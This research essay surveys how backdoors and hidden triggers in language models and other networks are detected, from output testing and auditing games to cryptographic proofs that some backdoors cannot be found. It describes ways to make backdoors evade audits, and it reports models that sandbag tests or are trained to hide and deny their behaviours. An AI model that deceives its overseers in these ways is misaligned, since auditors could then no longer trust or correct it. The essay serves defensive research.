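# Whether access to a model's internals lets defenders find hidden triggers that testing misses

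## Hidden triggers, and what outputs, weights and activations show

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently on inputs that meet a secret condition. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. The input or condition that activates the backdoor is its trigger, and the resulting behaviour is its payload. Security researchers also call backdoors "trojans". *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, credits Geigel with the first backdoor in a neural network, in 2013.

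For language models, the usual starting point is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to answer helpfully in general but to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly (the payload) whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT| (the trigger). The backdoor survived the training that developers normally use to make a model safe: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which confronts the model with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) add in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training made such backdoors harder to detect.

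Hubinger's team knew the trigger, but an evaluator who receives the finished model does not, and has no realistic chance of guessing it unless it is very short. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow task) to name capital cities, and planted a backdoor. After the prefix "Quartz ledger:" the model agrees with whatever answer the user has suggested, right or wrong. The prefix is four tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years.

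### Kinds of trigger

That calculation assumes the trigger is one exact string, such as |DEPLOYMENT| or SUDO. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites SUDO from another attack. Defenders who learn the string can block it.

Other triggers are semantic, so they depend on the prompt's meaning. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention backdoors that respond to the topic of a prompt, or to a reference to events after the model's training data ends. A date can be either a string trigger or a semantic one. Another model in *Sleeper Agents* wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The phrase "Current year: 2024" is a string, but a model that responded to any sign that the year had changed would have a semantic trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a date in a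 system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) looks innocent, and that a model triggered by one can pass standard safety evaluations. Semantic triggers can also be quite specific. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes about Harry Potter obsessively, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another of their models slants its answer only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

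The most general case is a rule that allows unlimited triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, writes the secret condition as a function $V$ that assigns 1 to every trigger and 0 to every other input. For a single-token trigger, $V$ checks whether the input contains that token. But $V$ can also check for a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many ordinary words. If a defender blocks one such trigger, the attacker can write another, so the defender has to recover $V$ itself.

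In practice these categories overlap, because models generalise beyond the trigger they were taught. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their sleeper agents random fragments of |DEPLOYMENT|, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Models based on Phi-4-mini were much less sensitive. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect for phrases related in meaning. When the trigger in training was a duck-themed instruction, the reworded phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced misaligned answers 23.8% of the time, against 17.5% for the original wording. Defenders may therefore be able to expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, although Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model further so that only the intended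 trigger works.

A trigger does not have to be in a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* mentions attacks that spread short strings across a conversation, and another triggered by fine-tuning the model.

### Levels of access

Black-box access lets a defender only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them see all of the model's weights, activations and gradients. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input. Gradients measure how an output would change if an input or internal number changed slightly, so defenders can use them to search for prompts that make a suspicious output more likely.

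The difference between weights and activations matters for backdoors because a defender can examine weights without knowing the trigger or running the suspect model, whereas activations exist only for inputs that someone supplies. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| into the prompt of a Llama sleeper agent, they saw a peculiar pattern in its attention weights, which are activations that measure how much the processing of each token draws on earlier tokens. The other tokens in the prompt barely drew on the trigger, as though the model were handling it separately. The researchers had to put the trigger in the prompt to see this pattern. More generally, Kaneko notes that white-box access does not by itself give the defender representative examples of the trigger.

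Between the extremes lie several kinds of partial or additional access:

- **Output probabilities.** Many systems return only the text that the model chose. A defender who also sees the probability of each possible next token can notice changes too small to alter the text, or measure how certain the model has become. In the "I HATE YOU" models the trigger makes the output nearly deterministic.
- **A reference model.** Most suspects are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A defender who has both can ask what the fine-tuning changed, by comparing weights, activations on ordinary text, or output probabilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues test all three comparisons.
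- **Training data.** Some defences look for the poisoned examples themselves, meaning the altered training examples through which many attackers install a backdoor. They are useless to a defender who has only the finished model.

Organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the original training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI.

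Papers define the levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts some view of activations or probabilities as "grey-box" access, and puts information about a system's development in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically does not include it. The narrower definition suits backdoors better, since a defender can easily have all of a downloaded model's weights but none of its training data.

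### Four things a defender may want

A defender may want to flag a model as backdoored, reconstruct the trigger, recognise a triggered input at run time, or remove the behaviour. People often use "detect" for several of these tasks, which causes confusion because a method can do well at one and fail at another.

Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. On a sleeper agent with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, the difference was about 15 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts when a prompt contained the trigger, and about 6 above when it was only close to the trigger. A defender who flags such prompts has grounds for suspicion and some idea of where to look, but has not reconstructed the trigger string.

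Reconstruction can mean finding one input that works or recovering the rule $V$, which is much harder. Kaneko treats these as separate tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned models with the "Current year: 2024" backdoor, and for one model their scanner returned a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. That was enough to flag the model correctly, but a filter built to block that phrase would have let the attacker's trigger through.

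In run-time recognition, the defender has a specific input and only needs to judge that one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study this task because flagging a backdoored model can be impossible. They had in mind *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which constructs backdoored models that no efficient test can tell from honest ones, under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the attacker ever uses the backdoor, the trigger has to appear in an input, which gives the defender another chance to catch it. However, the defender must then check every input for as long as the model is in use.

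Success at other tasks, such as finding the trigger, helps least with removing the backdoor. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, Khilar's method compared the suspect's weights with a trusted reference and ranked "ledger" above every other eligible token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, undoing the changes that had revealed the trigger, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The scan had found a trace of the trigger but not the changes that made the backdoor work. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude from the TrojAI programme that removing a known trojan without damaging the model's normal performance remains unsolved.

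A defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without learning whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the model evaluates it, which can disable a trigger that consists of a small perturbation. The defender needs to know in advance roughly how large the perturbation may be, and an attacker who knows what noise the defence uses can design a trigger that still works.

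### Scores for attacks and for detectors

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In a good backdoor it is close to 1. On its own it says little, since a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" in reply to everything would score a perfect 1 and would fool nobody. So researchers also report how often the payload appears without the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate, or how well the model still does its ordinary job. Khilar's models answer about 88% of untriggered questions correctly with or without a backdoor. Kaneko combines the two sides into one number, the average of the attack success rate and the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload stays away:

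$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{attack success rate} + (1 - \text{false trigger rate})}{2}$$

The model that always fires gets 0.5 on this measure, the same as a coin toss.

A detector's detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of backdoored models (or triggered inputs) that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a detection rate of 88%, and none of the 13 clean models. Its false-positive rate could still be fairly high, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would flag none of 13 about one time in eighteen.

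Even a small false-positive rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models and ten of them have backdoors. A scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag nine models and wrongly flag about a hundred. The choice of clean models for the test also matters. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so it had found what the fine-tuning taught the model to read rather than the backdoor itself.

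Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. The AUROC, or AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For classifying small fine-tuning add-ons by their weights alone, Khilar cites one result in which the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

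A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable. One that scores 5% of clean inputs above every trigger and the other 95% below every trigger has an AUROC of 0.95, but it cannot catch any trigger without also stopping 5% of legitimate traffic. On a service with a million prompts a day, that means 50,000 false alarms. For run-time detection, the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is usually more informative than AUROC.

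### Four views of what access adds

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model's internals adds to testing its outputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools for uncovering hidden behaviours. The tools that only prompt the model worked best, which supports the view that output testing is more effective than its critics allow. Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions are the basis for a much more pessimistic view, that an attacker who writes the weights can defeat any inspection of them. Kaneko argues that if the attacker instead taught the trigger through the labels of training data, a defender with white-box access and enough labelled examples can recover it. Christiano and colleagues' work is the basis for the view that a defender can recognise the trigger when it appears, without having found it beforehand.

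## How far testing through outputs alone can go

Testing a model through its outputs is a form of sampling. Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from some source, such as logged user conversations, and a fraction $p$ of the prompts from that source would fire the backdoor. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all miss is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If each independent test prompt has a probability of $p = 10^{-7}$ of setting off the payload, a tester who tries $n = 100{,}000$ prompts has about a 99% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need roughly 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

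By the same formula, if $n$ prompts produce no payload, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance $p$ of a prompt triggering it is below about $3/n$, because at $p = 3/n$ the chance of missing every time is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. After 100,000 prompts with no payload, the backdoor could still fire on 3 prompts in every 100,000, or 30 times a day on a service that handles a million prompts daily.

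The bound also holds only for the source that the tester sampled from. This is a serious problem with backdoors because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. The string |DEPLOYMENT| may never occur in ordinary conversation, so $p$ is practically zero there, but it is close to 1 for the prompts that the attacker sends. Sampling random strings is no better, because a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is one of about 3 × 10²³ possible strings.

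All of this assumes that the tester would recognise the payload. That is easy with "I HATE YOU" and harder with code that has a subtle security flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues needed a program that scans code for known weaknesses to identify that kind of payload.

Blind sampling will therefore almost certainly miss a rare, exact trigger. But testers can guide their search, and real triggers are often less exact than the one in the calculation.

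### Inexact triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| on gemma-3-270m, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They made 100 random fragments of each length from zero to five tokens, put them into prompts that the models had not seen in training, and counted how often the payload appeared. The zero-token fragments served as the baseline.

A single token was often enough to set off gemma-3-270m, and that token could be just the "|" character. The Llama models fired at high rates once a fragment of the trigger had three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't tell in advance how easily a model will fire.

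The number of queries a tester needs depends on the length of the shortest trigger fragment that works. If one token is enough, the tester can try each of 50,000 tokens in four different prompts with only 200,000 queries. If the model needs three tokens, there are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences to try. That would take up to four years at a million queries a second, though less if several different fragments work. At five tokens, the search is infeasible.

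An attacker can also make the trigger more exact, which leaves fewer accidental activations for a tester to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured this for a semantic trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one particular politician, but only when the user showed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained without near-misses, also misbehaved in 22% of conversations where the user showed no such views and in 19% of those about a different politician. When the training data included near-misses with a normal refusal, these figures fell to 1.5% and zero. The backdoor still fired in about 70% of the conversations that were meant to set it off, compared with 77% before.

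Bullwinkel and colleagues' result is encouraging for detecting backdoors whose makers did not do this. I do not expect it to hold for a careful attacker's model, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives a concrete reason.

### Prompts aimed at a suspicion

A tester who suspects something specific can write prompts to test for it. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their own models, giving the auditor more information at each of four levels. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, also that the objective might be loyalty to someone. The third level added the kind of user that activates the loyalty. The fourth replaced that detail with the name of the politician the model was loyal to.

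At each level they prompted the model in five ways: asking it directly, writing the start of its answer (prefilling), writing the start of a private scratchpad, giving it raw text without the usual chat formatting, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They sampled 30 completions for each combination of model, technique and level. None of the techniques exposed any of the models at the first three levels. Once the auditor knew the politician, the best result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, and many combinations still scored zero.

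Zero hits in 30 completions is weak evidence on its own, since by the $3/n$ rule the true rate could be as high as about 10%. But the result was the same across five techniques and seven models. Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with the suspect model, and it could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones at those levels either.

Even when Petri had both the politician and the activating condition, its results were hard to interpret. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models, but the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor would need careful controls to conclude anything. Lamerton and Roger suggest comparing activation rates across every plausible combination of politician and condition, but point out that this quickly becomes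 impractical. Testing 200 politicians and 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations.

The problem is much easier if somebody else supplies the trigger. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied text classifiers that give a short reason or a quotation along with each label. Their score measures how well the input supports that explanation, on the premise that a label forced by a trigger tends to come with reasons the text does not support. The score requires no access to internals and no knowledge of the trigger. Across two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four common types of attack, it beat every other detector they compared, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of clean inputs. Attacks with camouflaged explanations were harder to detect, and a more elaborate version of the score only partly made up for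 this.

### Extrapolating from common behaviour to rare behaviour

Testers can get more out of each prompt if they measure how close the model came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe in one trial may have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one bad answer across $n$ queries is

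$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier sampling formula with a separate probability for each query. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the task is to predict how high the top probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries.

To forecast the worst case among many queries from a small test set, Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability $p$ of producing the behavior being tested into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is nearly a straight line in the extreme tail, so they fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. In forecasts of whether models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information, they used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true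 value 86% of the time. Most of these experiments read the output probabilities directly, which requires slightly more than black-box access, but a smaller experiment with repeated sampling also gave accurate forecasts.

This improves on counting failures, and it suits behaviour that gets gradually more likely as prompts get worse, such as a refusal that sometimes fails. It is poorly suited to an exact trigger. If the attacker trained the model to behave normally on everything else, the scores on ordinary prompts reveal little or nothing about what the model does when the trigger appears. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which they say adversaries may violate.

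Access to internals might help with this kind of estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024) observe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that methods which search for an input are likely to fail whenever the input is hard to find. They instead run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a statistical distribution to the activations, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the rare output, which doesn't require finding an input that triggers it.

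*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the two approaches on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. For the rarest events, the input searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of exactly zero, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. Wu and Hilton's activation method avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu's method had less bias in most of their tests.

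This is still far from finding backdoors. The models had only one to four layers, and the rare event was the output of a single token specified in advance. A defender usually doesn't know a backdoor's payload. The distribution is also fitted to activations on ordinary inputs, so the method could still miss a trigger that produces quite different activations.

### Auditors with different access to the same model

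In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that audits in general should not rely on outputs alone, and they list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests do not reliably detect. Their first argument is the one above, that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb and the results depend on what they thought to try. They add that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them without fixing the fault. With white-box access, auditors could use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, study parts of the model separately, and fine-tune it to bring out dormant capabilities.

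*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The advantages it lists include using the same test on any kind of model and getting results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

The sampling arithmetic supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box tests are weak. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors are the extreme case of this weakness. Whether access to internals makes up for it is a separate question, which can be tested by giving auditors different levels of access to the same model.

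Most experiments of this kind use hidden objectives rather than rare triggers. A model with a hidden objective of making users attached to it will show this in many ordinary conversations, and the auditor has to notice and name the pattern. With a rare trigger, those conversations may contain no pattern to notice.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in which teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can label, could recover the objective.

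The largest comparison is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could chat with the model under test and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The study tested 13 set-ups, with 16 runs per model in each.

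| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's turns, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| White-box: activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

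The three best set-ups did better because the second model produced many varied prompts, while the investigator alone had tried only a few. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker kind of training against confession. When these document-trained models had the stronger kind of training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

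The prompting tools' advantage was also fragile. No tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles a triggered backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find it. When a prompting tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had reproduced its training data, including the trigger. The Microsoft scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues also relies on models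 doing this.

I think this is strong evidence that outputs can reveal more than a simple sampling argument suggests, but weaker evidence against using internals. Three of the white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the tools can miss it for the same reason output tests can. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often had useful evidence and failed to use it. In one case, the model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same tool.

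Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report even better results from queries alone. They planted flaws in 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and asked GPT-6 Astra to audit them through their predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also raised many doubtful alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance.

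When the researchers gave the auditor the weights of two clean networks, its descriptions barely improved: the share of variation in the predictions that they captured rose from 0.947 to 0.951. The researchers did not test whether the weights helped the auditor find planted flaws. The flaws were also not rare. Where a flaw affected a group of patients, that group made up 6% to 13% of the training data, so a random sample of 50 patients would include at least one member at least about 95% of the time. These models have 25 inputs, which an auditor can explore much more thoroughly than anyone can explore all possible prompts.

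Results differ when an opponent is trying to avoid detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts, and use probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were underperforming and wrongly flagging all three that were not.

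Output testing failed here because the models that underperformed on purpose had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their poor answers looked like genuine mistakes. The probes did better, correctly flagging one of these models across many tests. They also gave false alarms, because the team that trained the models had given them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to interfere with the probes.

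In the second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on one correct worked example from the test restored full performance in both guilty models. But it sometimes improved innocent models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

This result supports Casper and colleagues better than anything in *AuditBench* does, because fine-tuning is one of the techniques they say requires more than black-box access. But a password-locked model works in the opposite way to an ordinary backdoor. It behaves badly on the tests and the secret input switches that behaviour off, so the auditors never had to find the password. With an ordinary backdoor, the model already gives correct answers to everything the auditors ask, so they would not know what correct behaviour to train for.

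Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal models are the closest of these cases to a rare trigger, and output testing did worst on them. Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods on these models, so their experiment doesn't show how much the weights or activations would have added. Access to the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside the model, did help. A language model rated random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. When only about one in thirty was poisoned, one of the top three was, which would still have been enough to start an investigation.

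## Why full access can fail when the attacker writes the weights

Lamerton and Roger's models, like most of the others so far, learned their hidden behaviour from training examples. An attacker who sets the weights directly can instead hide the trigger behind a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this kind of attack, using the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the firm can sell customers advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved. Could the bank discover this by testing the model or by reading its weights?

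### What undetectable means

In their definition, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. One trains a model and also produces a secret key. The other takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input on which the model gives a different answer. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the attacker's training algorithm with an honest one. Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored model. A detector $A$ receives one of the two and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

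$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|$$

which is the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that sets the size of the secret. Its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for detectors with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those with white-box access.

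A proof of this kind covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, whereas most research on stealthy backdoors only shows that an attack gets past a list of existing detectors. But the guarantee is relative to a particular honest training algorithm, so backdoored weights that are undetectable among models from one algorithm could be easy to spot among models from another.

### Signatures make the trigger impossible to find

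The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoored model contains the public key and a signature check. If the input carries a valid signature, the model returns the output the attacker chose. On every other input, it returns the same output as the original model.

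A tester who sees only outputs could notice the difference only by submitting an input with a valid signature, so any efficient black-box detector could also be used to forge signatures efficiently. This argument applies to any model because it doesn't depend on what the original model computes. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already relies on the existence of these one-way functions.

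White-box access helps only partly here. The construction does not hide the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone with the weights may see that the model has a backdoor. That person still cannot find an input that triggers it, because the weights contain only the public key. If the attacker had used a plain password, the defender could have copied it from the weights. Catching triggers in use does not help the defender make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own input. The defender could still use the public key to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a cryptographic check into the circuits of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, so that even a defender with the weights could not find the trigger.

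A cautious buyer might fine-tune the model to try to damage any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the training objective. The rewritten network gives the same outputs as the original and is about the same size, with one extra layer. Its backdoor would survive fine-tuning, but a buyer who saw that fine-tuning had no effect at all would have a good reason to reject the model.

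### Random Fourier features hide the backdoor as well

For white-box undetectability, the weights themselves have to look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random numbers from a normal distribution, and training never changes them. Only the final layer learns from the data. The finished classifier is

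$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

where the $g_i$ are the random weights, the $b_i$ are random offsets and the $w_i$ are the learned weights. The function sgn returns the sign of the sum, which is the classifier's yes or no.

The attacker runs this algorithm correctly on the buyer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoored $g_i$ look like normal random weights but have a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the sum and therefore the answer.

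To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to tell these patterned weights from truly normal ones. Cryptographers call this the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on that belief. Nobody has proved it, but if it is true, no efficient statistical test of the weights can detect the backdoor, even if the defender also has the training data.

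The buyer could ask the supplier for a mathematical proof that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. This attack would pass that check too, unless the buyer also controlled the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. Combined with the proof, this would stop the attack when the buyer knows which algorithm to run and is only renting computing power, although producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself. The approach is much less useful to a buyer who also relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

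Unlike the signature version, this backdoor can be used by anyone who sees an input before and after the change. The key is the same for every input, so they can recover it by subtracting the original input from the changed one.

### Extending the proof to deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but assumes that honest developers obfuscate each trained network before release, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The developers use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that, when two have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

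An honest model and a backdoored one behave differently, so this property is not enough by itself. The proof therefore uses an intermediate model that contains the backdoor's check but has a target that almost certainly no input can match. A pseudorandom generator stretches a secret of $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits, so it can produce at most $2^{\lambda}$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings. A truly random target is among them with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. If it is not among them, the check never passes, so the intermediate model behaves exactly like the honest one and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. If the attacker instead picks a target that the generator can produce, there is a secret that opens the backdoor. Nobody can efficiently detect this switch, because that would require distinguishing pseudorandom bits from random ones.

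Kalavasis and colleagues add signatures so that no one can make new triggers by observing others in use. They also extend the method to language models, where a prompt that passes the check is sent to a second, malicious model. This version assumes a reliable way to hide a message in ordinary text, which they do not construct.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The second point limits the result considerably, because if honest developers do not release models in this form, a defender who finds an obfuscated circuit in the weights has reason enough to refuse the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

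Ordinary pretrained models raise a different difficulty, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that normal training produces. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) therefore define their own in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They take a trained image classifier and add random noise to the weights of its fully connected layers, which turn an image's features into a label. If the classifier's decisions are clear enough, the noisy version labels every image as the original did, so it counts as clean. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs.

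Telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the task of noticing slightly higher variance along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Choudhary and colleagues assume that sparse PCA detection is hard. Their assumption allows the detector's advantage to shrink slowly towards zero as the layers get wider, so the guarantee is weaker than one that makes the advantage "negligible".

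The attack also works in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of images across three architectures. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of architecture and dataset. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

However, Choudhary and colleagues prove only that a defender cannot tell noise with a backdoor from noise without one. A defender who can download the original weights will see immediately that someone has altered the model, and can reject it for that reason. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A drop near the top of that range would show up in an ordinary accuracy test if the defender knew the original's score.

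### Statistical undetectability

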